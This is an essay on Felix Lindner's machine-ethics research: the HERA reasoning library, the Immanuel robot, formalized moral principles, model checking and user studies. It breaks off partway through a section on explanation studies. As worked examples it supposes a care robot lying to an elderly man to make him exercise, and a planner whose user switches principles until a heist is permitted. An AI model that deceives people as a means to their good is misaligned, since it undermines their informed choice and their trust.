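# Felix Lindner's case for explicitly ethical machines that reason with several moral principles

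## What an explicitly ethical machine is, and why Lindner wanted one

Felix Lindner was a German computer scientist who worked on machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with building machines whose behaviour meets moral standards. According to the CV in the slides for *Social Robotics* (2019), a lecture course by Lindner, Wächter and Nebel, he began studying computer science at Hamburg in 2002 and finished a dissertation there in 2015 on how robots should move among people. He became a lecturer at Freiburg the same year, and junior professor for explainable artificial intelligence at Ulm in October 2019. He died on 23 April 2023 after a long illness. Ulm University's page *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner* lists among his interests ensuring that robots are "making the right decisions for the right reasons".

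Lindner built HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) with the philosopher Martin Mose Bentzen and the Freiburg computer scientist Bernhard Nebel. HERA is a software library that takes a description of a situation and tests the available actions against several formalized ethical principles, which is why it is called "hybrid". Immanuel, a talking robot head, runs HERA and explains its moral judgments to people. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) is the main early account of both.

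### Four kinds of ethical machine

The usual vocabulary for machines of this sort comes from the philosopher James Moor. Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguished the following:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has a design that makes it behave acceptably without any ethical reasoning of its own. Cash machines that pay out the right amount are an example, and so are cockpit alarms that warn pilots when the ground is near.
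- An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them to decide what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments too, but also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor thought robot ethics should aim at explicit agents, because full agency might never be possible for a robot and implicit agency was not enough for machines that were becoming more autonomous.

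A case from the 2017 paper illustrates the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A care robot must get Mr. Smith, an unmotivated elderly man, to exercise. It could tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails, and the lie would work. Suppose one manufacturer sells a robot that can say only a fixed set of true sentences. This robot is an implicit ethical agent, because it never lies to Mr. Smith but only for lack of the option. Another manufacturer's robot is an explicit ethical agent. It has the lie among its options, along with a description of what would follow (a false belief, then motivation, then exercise, then health), and it tests the lie against a principle. The lie fails under the principle of double effect, which tolerates harm as a side effect but never as a means, because the false belief is the means to Mr. Smith's health. A visitor might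 never notice a difference, since neither robot lies, but only the second could give a reason for not lying, and its verdict would change if someone gave it a different principle.

In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) objected to defining explicitly ethical machines by their internal logic, which regulators usually can't inspect. They proposed a definition based on behaviour instead. Under this definition, a machine is explicitly ethical in a given choice if the best available theory of its behaviour sorts its options into ethical and unethical ones, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always pick an ethical one. A floor cleaner that provably never pushes a toddler down the stairs is therefore only implicitly ethical, however it chooses its movements. The same is true of a machine that receives a table of utilities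 and computes the best total.

By the standard of Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, much of what HERA does would count as implicitly ethical, because in its basic form it works from utilities that a person has typed in and returns a fixed verdict. But they wanted to know when product liability stops being adequate, and what a manufacturer can promise matters to that question. Lindner and his co-authors wanted a machine whose reasons people could read and dispute. For that purpose, the relevant criterion is Moor's, which concerns what the machine represents and reasons with, and HERA meets it.

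Lindner did not make much of the label. The 2017 paper uses "morally competent robots" and "ethical reasoning agents" but never "explicit ethical agent". *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, a 2021 paper by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues on which Lindner was third author, uses "explicitly ethical agent" at the start and credits Moor. Its first author, the computer scientist Louise Dennis, also gave a talk that year called *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017), whose title would fit Lindner's programme well, is by the robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz.

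Moor's classification does not specify how a machine acquires its ethics. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) described top-down and bottom-up approaches. In a top-down approach, designers choose an existing moral theory and give the machine the ability to apply it. In a bottom-up approach, they give the machine examples of desirable and undesirable choices, and it forms its own procedure for unfamiliar cases. HERA's principles are top-down, but an explicitly ethical machine can also be built bottom-up. Moor allowed that a machine might acquire its ethical knowledge by training a neural network, and GenEth, one of the systems Dennis and Slavkovik surveyed, uses machine learning on professional ethicists' judgments to arrive at a principle that it can then state.

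### The argument for explicit machines

Lindner and his co-authors don't lay out their case step by step, but it starts from the claim that robots will face choices that matter morally. The 2017 paper's examples are self-driving cars, robots that move through social environments and robots that give moral advice. Dennis and Slavkovik explained why the matter had become pressing only recently. Industrial robots had long been able to kill someone, but they worked in areas that only trained staff could enter, while the machines that shared space with people, such as automated pool cleaners, were too weak to do harm. Automated cars and assisted-living devices are dangerous and share space with people. Buyers also adapt off-the-shelf software to tasks its developers never foresaw, so the developers can't deal with every ethical problem in advance.

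The 2017 paper's examples include a runaway trolley and a sinking boat. The paper grants that such cases are only "more or less realistic", but holds that cases with the same structure turn up in everyday decisions. Mr. Smith's robot is the best evidence it offers, since any machine with the job of changing a person's habits will have some manipulative options.

It doesn't follow that the machine should do the moral reasoning. Dennis and Slavkovik, who were sympathetic to explicitly ethical machines, thought it "clearly better" to build implicitly ethical ones where possible, because designers can then evaluate the moral choices during construction and give assurances about them. They held that explicit agency is the only option where the setting is too complex or unpredictable for that. This seems right, and it considerably narrows the case for explicit reasoning, which a cash machine, for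 example, doesn't need. One machine can also combine the two designs. ETHAN, a system that Dennis and others tested on an unmanned aircraft, treats normal operation as ethical by default and reasons explicitly about ethical risks only in emergencies. In one scenario, the aircraft swerved left, which meant damaging itself and airport equipment, rather than swerve right and also risk hitting people, or carry on and risk colliding with a manned aircraft.

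In unpredictable settings, the obvious alternative is to give the robot a goal and let it find the best way there. Lindner and colleagues worried that robots which merely optimize might choose actions that do considerable harm "just because the final goal is optimal". In Mr. Smith's case, for example, they assigned −1 to the false belief, +5 to his health and −5 to his ill health. Anyone who adds these up will recommend the lie, and would recommend it just as firmly if the robot had to frighten him every morning, as long as the total stayed positive. Adding up consequences doesn't separately account for the principle that one shouldn't get results by deceiving people.

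This argument is about what could happen, and the paper reports no robot that did harm in this way. A defender of optimization can answer that the numbers were wrong, and that the optimizer will stop lying if the penalty for deception is large enough. That answer works for any single case, but the designer then has to find a penalty that gives acceptable results in every situation the robot will meet, including those where the benefit of deception is very large. A rule against bad means doesn't depend on the penalty in the same way. It does depend on somebody having marked the false belief as bad, so a designer who uses explicit principles still has to make value judgments. Lindner and his co-authors didn't reject optimization outright. Utilitarianism is one of HERA's principles, and they objected to a robot that has no others.

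A stated principle lets the machine give reasons for its verdicts. Immanuel can tell a person that lying is impermissible under the principle of double effect because it would use a bad means. Moor thought such justifications would be the most credible test of a robot's ethical competence, because people disagree about ethics so often that comparing verdicts settles little.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues doubted this. Different moral theories often recommend the same action, so a machine with a clever enough "rationalisation engine" could give a respectable reason for nearly everything it did, even if something else caused the behaviour. This warning is hard to dispute for machines in general, but it has less force against HERA. The program that computes the verdict also records which conditions of the principle the action satisfied or violated, and Immanuel's explanation draws on that record,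 so the reason it gives is the one that produced the verdict. Both can still be wrong about the world. If Mr. Smith would have taken up exercise anyway, the robot's explanation would be valid in form but false about him.

### Checking the machine before use

A stated principle also lets outsiders inspect the machine before anyone switches it on. Lindner worked on this with Dennis, Bentzen and Michael Fisher in the 2021 paper. They began from the fact that any explicitly ethical machine needs a written record of values, which they called an ethical encoding. In a utilitarian system the encoding consists of utilities for outcomes, while in a Kantian one it records which people an action affects, for better or worse, and what the action is for.

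An encoding that is right in one context may be wrong in another. The simplest example is a home system that saves energy by switching off lights whenever the result has a utility above zero. Having the lights off is worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off the lights scores 1 − 10 = −9, so they stay on. At night it scores 1, so they go off. They also go off during the day, because sunlight keeps visibility good and the −10 doesn't apply. With a single value for poor visibility, the system would either leave people in the dark in the evening or keep the lights on all night.

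Dennis and colleagues handled this by pairing each context with a guard formula, a logical statement such as "it is night", and with an update that says how the encoding should differ while the statement is true. They built the idea into a program called JUNO, which has HERA inside it. JUNO works in a cycle:

1. It takes in new information and draws inferences from it.
2. It returns to a default encoding and applies every update whose guard is currently true.
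3. It passes the resulting model to HERA, which works out the permissible actions.
4. It carries out one of these, or does nothing if there are none.

Two contexts can hold at once, as when a fire breaks out at night. The authors therefore required that contexts that can overlap never assign different values to the same thing. With this rule, the order of the updates doesn't matter, but the rule leaves out real conflicts between contexts, which they listed as future work.

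Their test case was a smart home that could turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. The system using utilitarian reasoning turned on the console to quiet noisy children whenever a parent wanted to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. Kantian reasoning forbids using people merely as means, so with it the system turned on the console only when the parent wanted to wrap presents, which benefit the children.

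For the proof they used model checking, a technique in which a program works through all the possible runs of a system and tests whether a logical property holds in every one. Here the runs covered all combinations and sequences of contexts. The property was

□(B(fire) ⟹ ◇D(evacuate)),

which means that it is always the case that, if the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually attempt an evacuation. The checker proved this automatically for both the utilitarian and the Kantian version.

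Even a property that seems obvious may need proof. In her 2021 talk, Dennis showed an encoding of a smart home that would not evacuate people. It used the principle of double effect and assigned −1 to people leaving the house and +10 to people being safe. Each line of the encoding is reasonable by itself, but two features seem capable of causing the failure. Leaving the house was a negative consequence and, in a fire, also the only way to safety, so the principle could count it as an intended harm. People also had to be able to see in order to leave, so an evacuation order in the dark would have no effect. The published version assigns leaving a value of zero when there is a fire. A model checker that finds such a failure returns the sequence of events that leads to it, which is useful if householders want to adjust the values themselves, as the authors expected.

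This is the best answer to the complaint that only implicitly ethical machines can come with assurances, but it is partial. The formula describes what the agent believes and attempts, so the proof doesn't cover a broken smoke detector. A model can also be too simple. Dennis and Slavkovik described an earlier check of a rescue robot on a 5-by-5 grid, where the computed chances of a successful rescue differed greatly from those in physical experiments, largely because the modelled environment was unlike the real one.

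A model checker also can't establish that the encoding contains the right values. Lindner and his co-authors acknowledged this in the paper's ethics statement, where they asked who counts as a stakeholder, who gets left out, and when society's values should override a user's. They also noted that the same technique could produce context-dependent unethical behaviour. Two of them, Dennis and Fisher (2024), later argued in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that even eliciting values from stakeholders isn't enough to guarantee that such a system is correct.

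### Whether a machine that judges is a moral agent

A different kind of objection is that although HERA computes verdicts, this does not amount to morality. At a 2019 seminar where Lindner presented HERA, the roboticist Raja Chatila argued in a tutorial that computational systems cannot make ethical decisions, because ethical discernment is not merely a computational process. *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019) includes summaries of both talks.

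Lindner took up the question in the robot-ethics part of his Freiburg course. The slides (Lindner, Wächter and Nebel 2019, *Social Robotics*) define a moral agent as a being that can make moral judgments based on some notion of right and wrong and can be held responsible for its actions. HERA arguably makes such judgments, but it can't be held responsible for what it does. The slides go through three responses to this gap, following an article by the philosopher David Gunkel.

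The first response, instrumentalism, holds that robots are tools, however sophisticated, and that responsibility stays with people, so "it was the computer" is never an excuse. The slides object that an autonomous car replaces the driver, not the old car, and that it sounds odd to say AlphaGo's programmers beat Lee Sedol when they had little idea what moves it would make. The second response is to build machines that respond to moral situations and to hold them at least partly accountable. Against this, the slides cite Noel Sharkey's objection that a robot equipped with all the laws of war still couldn't be ethical in the way a human is, since judges know how little blind rule-following is worth. The third response spreads moral agency over networks of people, institutions and machines, but the slides note that someone still has to decide who is responsible for what. They conclude only that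 the second and third responses "could yield positive answers" to whether a robot can be a moral agent. Because the slides are teaching material, none of the positions they lay out should be taken as Lindner's own.

Moor replied more directly that a chess computer plays well without consciousness or free will because it gets the right information and processes it properly, and he saw no reason why competent ethical decisions should need more. As for responsibility, people can repair or reprogram a robot that acts badly. This is a limited notion of responsibility, and it leaves an injured person with only the robot's makers and owners to blame. That doesn't undermine the argument for explicit machines, which only requires robots that can sort permissible actions from impermissible ones and show how they did it. The argument is compatible with the instrumentalist view that the people who wrote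 the encoding are responsible for the result. A written encoding even helps to hold them responsible, since it shows what they decided.

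## How one machine can hold several moral principles, and who chooses

"Hybrid" has two main uses in machine ethics. It often describes systems that combine rules from their designers with learning from data. In HERA's name, it refers to the several ethical principles, which Lindner and colleagues presented as the novelty of their library in 2017. Lindner's abstract for the 2019 seminar, in the proceedings edited by Fisher and colleagues, describes agents that compute verdicts "under various ethical principles" and doesn't mention learning. In the 2017 paper, a robot can revise its beliefs about what people value, but "hybrid" doesn't refer to that. A third use is for a single theory that combines concern for consequences with concern for intentions and means. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) called the principle of double effect hybrid in this sense in *Towards Contrastive Explanations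 for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*.

### How HERA describes a situation

HERA can apply several principles to the same case because it keeps the description of the case separate from the principles. The description is a causal agency model, which has six parts:

- a set of actions, with refraining from action as one of them
- a set of consequences, each of which either occurs or doesn't
- structural equations, which state what each consequence depends on
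- a list of what the agent intends with each action
- utilities, which are whole numbers for how good or bad the actions and consequences are
- a set of options, each of which contains exactly one action

The equations can't run in a circle, so the program can start from an action and work out the consequences step by step. For the care robot that considers lying to Mr. Smith, the equations are:

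- false belief := lie
- motivation := false belief
- exercise := motivation
- health := exercise

By lying, the robot intends Mr. Smith's health and not his false belief.

Some principles also depend on what caused what. HERA treats one event as a but-for cause of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. It checks this by setting the first event to false, overriding its equation, and recomputing the rest. If the robot lies but Mr. Smith doesn't believe it, he isn't motivated, doesn't exercise and doesn't become healthy. His false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health.

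### Three principles applied to one lie

In the definitions below, a consequence is good if it has positive utility and bad if it has negative utility. The absence of an event can also be good or bad, as when five people don't die.

The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying to Mr. Smith scores −1 for the false belief and +5 for his health, for a total of 4, while refraining scores −5 for his ill health. The principle therefore permits the lie and forbids refraining.

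The Pareto principle permits an option unless an alternative dominates it. Option X dominates option Y if three things hold:

1. X has every good consequence that Y has.
2. X has a good consequence that Y lacks, or Y has a bad consequence that X lacks.
3. Y has every bad consequence that X has.

One option dominates another if choosing it instead makes something better and nothing worse. Neither lying nor refraining dominates the other, because lying adds a false belief and refraining means Mr. Smith loses his health. The Pareto principle therefore permits both.

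The principle of double effect looks at intentions and causes too. Bentzen had already formalized it for another robot dilemma in 2016. In the 2017 version, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of the consequences that the action causes add up to more than zero.

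The lie meets four of these conditions. Lying has no utility of its own in this model, the robot intends only health, and the sum is 4. But the lie fails the fourth condition, the rule against bad means. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself can instead give the action a utility of −1, and the lie then fails the first condition. The principle forbids the lie either way, but the robot would give a different reason.

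### The trolley and the boat

The 2017 paper applies the same principles to two other dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, diverting it to a side track where it will kill one. Each death counts −1 and each survival +1, so throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and leaving it alone scores 1 − 5 = −4. In the second, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest man into the sea, he dies and three others survive; otherwise, all four drown. Throwing him overboard scores −1 + 3 = 2, and keeping him aboard scores −4.

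| Principle | Throw the switch | Leave the switch | Throw the man overboard | Keep him aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Pareto | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Double effect | Permits | Not applicable | Permits | Not applicable |

"Not applicable" reflects the choice to model refraining as having no direct consequences. Elsewhere in the paper, Lindner and his co-authors call refraining permissible under double effect.

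The Pareto principle separates the two cases. Whether or not the bystander pulls the switch, somebody dies who would otherwise have lived. In the boat, the big man dies either way, so throwing him overboard makes nobody worse off.

The double-effect verdict on the boat is harder to accept, since using one man's death to save three looks like a clear case of a bad means. Lindner and colleagues replied that the action is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would have drowned anyway. That is true in their model, but the verdict doesn't depend on it. If the man had a life jacket and would have survived the sinking, the crew's action would cause his death. His death still wouldn't cause the rescue, because in the model's equations the boat stays afloat when the crew throws him out, whether or not he dies. The sum would be −1 + 3 = 2, and the action would pass all five conditions.

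Philosophers call this old difficulty for the principle of double effect the problem of closeness. An agent can nearly always claim to need only the victim's removal, not the victim's death. In HERA, the modeller has to settle the matter. If the model includes "the man goes overboard" as a bad consequence in its own right, then a bad consequence causes the rescue, and the principle forbids the action. Adding that one line to the model reverses the verdict, even though the formula stays the same.

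The but-for test also can't deal with cases of pre-emption. If someone shoots a man who is already about to die of poison, the shot is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would have died without it. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) acknowledged this weakness in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. They pointed to more elaborate definitions by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, but kept the simple test because it was enough for their examples. The weakness matters for double effect because the fifth condition adds up only what the action causes, so a robot that used this test could ignore any harm that was going to happen anyway. In the original boat case, the man's death drops out of the sum, which becomes +3.

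### Three reasons for having several principles

Lindner and colleagues gave three reasons for principle pluralism, the choice to give a machine several principles instead of picking one as correct. One was that an action which several principles permit "might be more likely to be acceptable to more people". This is plausible, but the boat case counts against it, since all three principles permit throwing the man overboard and many people would surely still object.

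Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the principles aren't independent. If option X dominates option Y, X has everything good about Y, nothing bad that Y lacks, and at least one improvement, so X must have the higher total utility. Nothing can therefore dominate an option with the highest total, and the Pareto principle permits everything the utilitarian principle permits. When both permit an action, the Pareto verdict adds no support. The principle of double effect can add some, but all three principles use the same model, so a mistake in the equations or utilities can make all three verdicts wrong.

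Another reason was that conflicting verdicts can prompt a robot to signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask people what they think is right. This is the best of the three reasons, and the lie to Mr. Smith shows how it could work. A purely utilitarian robot would lie without hesitation, while one that also checked double effect would find a conflict and could ask a relative or a nurse first. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen had Immanuel voice this kind of uncertainty in conversations with people.

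But the reliability of this signal depends on which principles the robot has. In the boat case all three principles agree, so a robot that hesitated only when they conflicted would throw the man overboard without asking anyone. Asking also takes time, which a care robot usually has but a bystander at a railway switch doesn't.

The remaining reason was that different moral views could give robots different personalities. This supports building a software library of many principles for designers to choose from. It doesn't show that any single robot should have more than one, since robots with one principle each could have different personalities just as well.

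None of these reasons provides a way to settle a disagreement between principles. HERA's program takes one model and one principle and returns one judgment, and the 2017 paper describes no step that combines the judgments. Even its extension for robots with uncertain information about people's values calculates a separate degree of belief for each principle. A person therefore has to choose between the principles, either when building the model or when using the system. By contrast, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, set out to understand how robots can reconcile the different outcomes of different ethical frameworks.

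### What the modeller decides: the Kantian principle

The modeller's role is easiest to see in the principle that Lindner and Bentzen took from Immanuel Kant. In the second formulation of his categorical imperative, Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen wanted a version precise enough for a program to apply, and weren't trying to give the correct interpretation of Kant.

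Instead of utilities, their Kantian models list the people who matter morally (including the agent), the goals of each action, and whom each action or consequence affects, positively or negatively. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

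"Means" has two definitions:

- Under Reading 1, an action treats someone as a means if it brings about something that affects them and that in turn causes one of the goals.
- Under Reading 2, it is enough that any direct consequence of the action affects them.

The choice between Reading 1 and Reading 2 can reverse a verdict. Bentzen and Lindner (2018) showed this with the trolley problem in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, a shorter version of the paper. Under Reading 1, the person on the side track isn't a means, because his death does nothing to save the five, so the bystander may throw the switch. Under Reading 2, he is a means, and since he gains nothing from the goal, the bystander may not throw it. Bentzen and Lindner thought Reading 1 was closer to ordinary usage and Reading 2 closer to what some people expect of a Kantian ethics. They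 left the modeller to choose whichever is "more useful for a given application".

In a more peculiar example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness. Alice's happiness affects Alice and causes that goal, so she is a means but not an end, and the principle forbids the gift. Utilitarianism and double effect would permit it, since everyone is better off and nothing bad happens. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the gift becomes permissible, although nothing else in the model has changed. Lindner and Bentzen accepted that the principle is demanding, because a passenger has to include the taxi driver's earnings among the goals of the ride. For a robot, the principle may be too easy to satisfy, because a designer can make an action permissible by adding an item to the robot's list of goals.

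The principle can also be surprisingly lenient. It permits amputating a leg to save the patient's life, which double effect strictly forbids as a bad means to a good end. It permits the robot's lie for the same reason, although Kant condemned lying even from kindness. Mr. Smith's false belief makes him a means, but he is also an end because the goal is his own health. In the boat case, the other three principles agree, but this one would differ if the model records that being thrown overboard affects the man. He would then be a means to a rescue from which he gains nothing, so the principle would forbid the crew to throw him.

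This principle doesn't account for some duties. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks on, he isn't using her for anything, so the principle permits both rescuing her and leaving her. Lindner and Bentzen therefore added a "meritorious principle", which requires choosing, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then save her. This is one way to combine two principles, using the first to rule out actions and the second to rank the rest.

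Lindner and Bentzen couldn't handle Kant's example of wasted talent. Bob could become a great artist but prefers to be lazy and enjoy life. He harms nobody, and both goals benefit him alone, so neither rule distinguishes between the options. Kant held that laziness fails to advance humanity, but Lindner and Bentzen couldn't say what such advancement would be apart from happiness. They could have added people who would enjoy Bob's art, but that would have given the right answer for the wrong reason, since Kant regarded this as a duty to oneself.

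In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) criticized the formalization for resting on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The suicide case in the 2018 paper supports this criticism. The principle forbids Bob to kill himself to escape pain because the model is built on the assumption that being dead can't affect him positively. If a modeller added one entry counting the end of his pain as a benefit, the same formula would permit the suicide.

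Olson instead formalized Kant's first formulation, which asks whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose did the same. A false promise to get money fails, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. This version needs no list of who is affected, but it needs other judgments, such as which facts about the world to include and how to describe the action. Olson conceded that murder might pass if someone described it as destroying "a collection of cells". Lindner and Bentzen's version is weaker because deciding who is affected is subjective, but a formalization that avoids this problem still depends on what people write into the model.

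### What the user decides: "Why A rather than B?"

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, gave the choice of principle to the user. Their system works with AI planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It judges whole plans by one of three principles:

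- Act-deontology permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no reachable state is better than the one in which it ends.
- The do-no-harm principle, which HERA also contained in 2017, permits a plan if its actions cause none of the bad facts that hold at the end.

The user questions a plan by asking "Why A rather than B?" and naming a principle. The system then goes through the following steps:

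1. It adds two constraints to the planning problem, that the plan must include B and that it must satisfy the principle.
2. It runs the planner on the new problem. If there is no solution, it drops the principle and tries again, so that it can show what is wrong with B.
3. It works out why each plan is permissible or impermissible.
4. It puts the two reasons side by side in a short text, after which the user can ask again.

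The system imposes each principle differently. For act-deontology, it deletes all the bad actions. For do-no-harm, it tracks which bad facts have been produced by actions and requires that none of them remain at the end. For utilitarianism, it tries the possible final states from best to worst until the planner can reach one, then checks whether that state also meets the original goal.

To find reasons, the system looks for the smallest sets of facts that decide the verdict. If a plan contains two bad actions, either is sufficient to make it impermissible under act-deontology. Removing only one would leave the plan impermissible, so the system names both as the necessary reason, which tells the user what would have to change.

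The paper's main example is a railway conductor who faces the trolley problem with a planner that applies the do-no-harm principle. The planner recommends leaving the lever alone. When the conductor asks why, the planner explains that pulling it would cause one death, while leaving it alone doesn't cause the other five. Still dissatisfied, the conductor asks the same question under utilitarianism. The planner now answers that pulling is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one, and the conductor pulls the lever.

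This works well for understanding the options, and a user study suggested that such explanations help people predict a robot's verdicts. It is less reassuring as a way of deciding, because the conductor rejected a verdict, changed the principle and got permission. The second answer justified refraining as permissible under do-no-harm and pulling as permissible under utilitarianism, but left out that utilitarianism forbids refraining. Krarup and colleagues say the process continues until users understand the plan or find one "that meets their moral standards".

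Those standards may be poor. The same paper opens with the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired jewel thief uses his care robot to plan burglaries. In the paper's version, Frank wants to stage a heist to impress Jennifer, the woman he loves, and the plan is permissible under his own principle because impressing her has the highest utility. He could ask why they are performing a heist rather than buying her flowers, and compare the answers under other principles, but he would not have to act on an answer he disliked. His choice of utilities matters as much as his choice of principle, since a utilitarian who counted the victims' losses might well forbid the heist.

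A fixed principle wouldn't remove this problem, because someone would have to fix it, and that person could also choose badly. But it matters who chooses. In Krarup and colleagues' 2020 forerunner of the system, a robot could either beg Frank to exercise or lie to him, and a moderator examining its behaviour named the principle. Under act-deontology, the robot was permitted to beg but not to lie. A moderator with no stake in the plan has less reason than Frank to look for a convenient principle, and a manufacturer could go further by limiting which principles the user may name.

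## Using the robot to teach and study moral reasoning

Lindner and his co-authors had Immanuel discuss dilemmas with people to get them to think about their own views. HERA and its explanations can also teach people how moral principles differ. The researchers drew testable hypotheses about human judgment from HERA's formal models. These uses need different kinds of evidence, since someone can learn to predict a utilitarian robot's verdicts without thinking about their own views.

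### Talking to Immanuel about lying

In the 2017 paper on HERA, Lindner and colleagues supported "the idea of using robots as a tool for self-reflection". They held that people can benefit from discussing dilemmas with a robot, and that some become more aware of their own moral views by doing so. They cited a short report on Immanuel as evidence, but its abstract, reproduced in *Felix Lindner Publications*, describes research on joint moral reasoning with the robot only as planned. The 2017 study of conversations about lying is better evidence.

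In that study, Lindner and colleagues had participants talk with Immanuel about whether lying was permissible in a given situation. The robot first voiced uncertainty, then disagreed with whatever view the participant held, and finally asked for a justification. The researchers looked at how certain participants were, what arguments they gave, and whether they tended towards utilitarian judgments or deontological ones, which rest on duties rather than results. The more utilitarian participants were initially more certain of their view than the more deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end. Both groups included people who defended lying and people who argued against it, and Lindner and colleagues concluded that social robots need finer-grained representations of moral reasons.

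This only weakly supports the claim about self-reflection. Participants whose certainty changed may have reconsidered their reasons, or they may have given in to a robot that disagreed with them. Since Immanuel followed the same script with everyone, the study can't separate the robot's effect from the effect of having to give reasons, which a questionnaire could also have asked for. The variety of arguments is better evidence for a different point, that a person's general leaning doesn't determine what they think about a particular lie.

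Some participants in these early conversations didn't accept the choice they were given. In one dilemma, a runaway train carrying four miners would crash unless the protagonist diverted it onto a side track, where it would kill another miner. One participant hoped the protagonist could alert someone who could then warn the person on the track. Others thought it didn't matter what the protagonist did, because neither option was better.

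Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, built both reactions into Immanuel. They used a strict principle inspired by Isaac Asimov, which forbids a plan if it ends in something bad that another plan would have avoided. In the train case, this rules out both options. The robot can then give the fatalistic answer that either option will do, or suggest a creative alternative that changes the situation so that something is permissible. For example, instead of lying to Mr. Smith, it could remind him how great life is with his grandchildren. The researchers had to write these alternatives into the model by hand.

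They then showed 200 people online four videos in which Immanuel gave a fatalistic, a utilitarian, a deontological and a creative answer to a dilemma. Of the 64 people given the train case, 39 preferred the creative answer, as did 57 of the 73 given the lie to Mr. Smith. In a third case, a child wanted to watch a film that a parent had forbidden. Of the 63 people given this case, 31 preferred the deontological answer, which was to obey the parent, and 19 preferred the creative one. Lindner and colleagues suggested that creative answers appeal most when people have no clear preference between the given options.

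Of the 200 participants, 175 agreed that the four versions of Immanuel had different personalities. This somewhat supports the idea that designers can create robot personalities by choosing different principles, although the researchers had asked participants about this directly. The creative robot, which looks for a third option, was popular. That is good behaviour in a care robot, but a person who wants to find out what they think about lying will learn less from a robot that avoids the question.

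### How people react to a robot that hesitates

The best reason for giving a robot several principles was that it could hesitate and ask for advice when they conflict. Stellmach and Lindner (2018), in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, tested how people react to such hesitation. They showed 80 German speakers a video in which Immanuel described the footbridge dilemma, where pushing a big man off a bridge would kill him but stop a trolley from killing five people. In both versions of the video, Immanuel said it would push the man, but in one it added "hm" and "I think", spoke more slowly, and made many unnecessary eye and head movements. Participants then rated how much blame the robot would deserve and judged whether pushing the man would be wrong.

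In the whole sample, participants did not blame the uncertain robot significantly more than the certain one (p = .052), and the median rating was 4 out of 5 for both. Stellmach and Lindner then excluded the 27 people who had already heard of trolley problems, because they might have made up their minds without listening carefully. Among the remaining 53, the median was 5 for the uncertain robot and 3.5 for the certain one (p = .029). Similar shares of participants thought pushing was wrong (77% for the uncertain robot, 73% for the certain one), and hesitation had no significant effect on how warm, competent or moral the robot seemed.

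The finding is tentative because it appeared only after the researchers excluded a third of the sample. Its cause is also unclear. Stellmach and Lindner had expected a hesitant robot to seem more human and therefore more blameworthy, but they didn't measure how human it seemed. They also suggested that a hesitant robot may appear to have thought about the consequences, and that people blame deliberate wrongdoing more than impulsive wrongdoing.

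In the video, Immanuel hesitated but didn't ask anyone for advice, and then chose an action that 66 of the 80 participants said they wouldn't take. The study therefore isn't evidence against the kind of robot Lindner and his co-authors had proposed, which hesitates so that a person can decide. But it suggests that people won't be more lenient with a robot just because it sounds unsure, and that they may be harsher. If so, manufacturers have an incentive to make robots sound more certain than they are, which would deprive users of the warning that hesitation is meant to give.

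### Teaching how principles differ

Krarup and colleagues tested whether people can learn a robot's principle from its explanations. They recruited 300 people online and analysed data from 245, excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Each participant read the trolley problem and a robot's verdict on it, with a reason based on act-deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle. Each reason had a non-contrastive version and a contrastive version, which also judged the alternative, so there were six conditions. The contrastive utilitarian version, for example, added that refraining would be impermissible.

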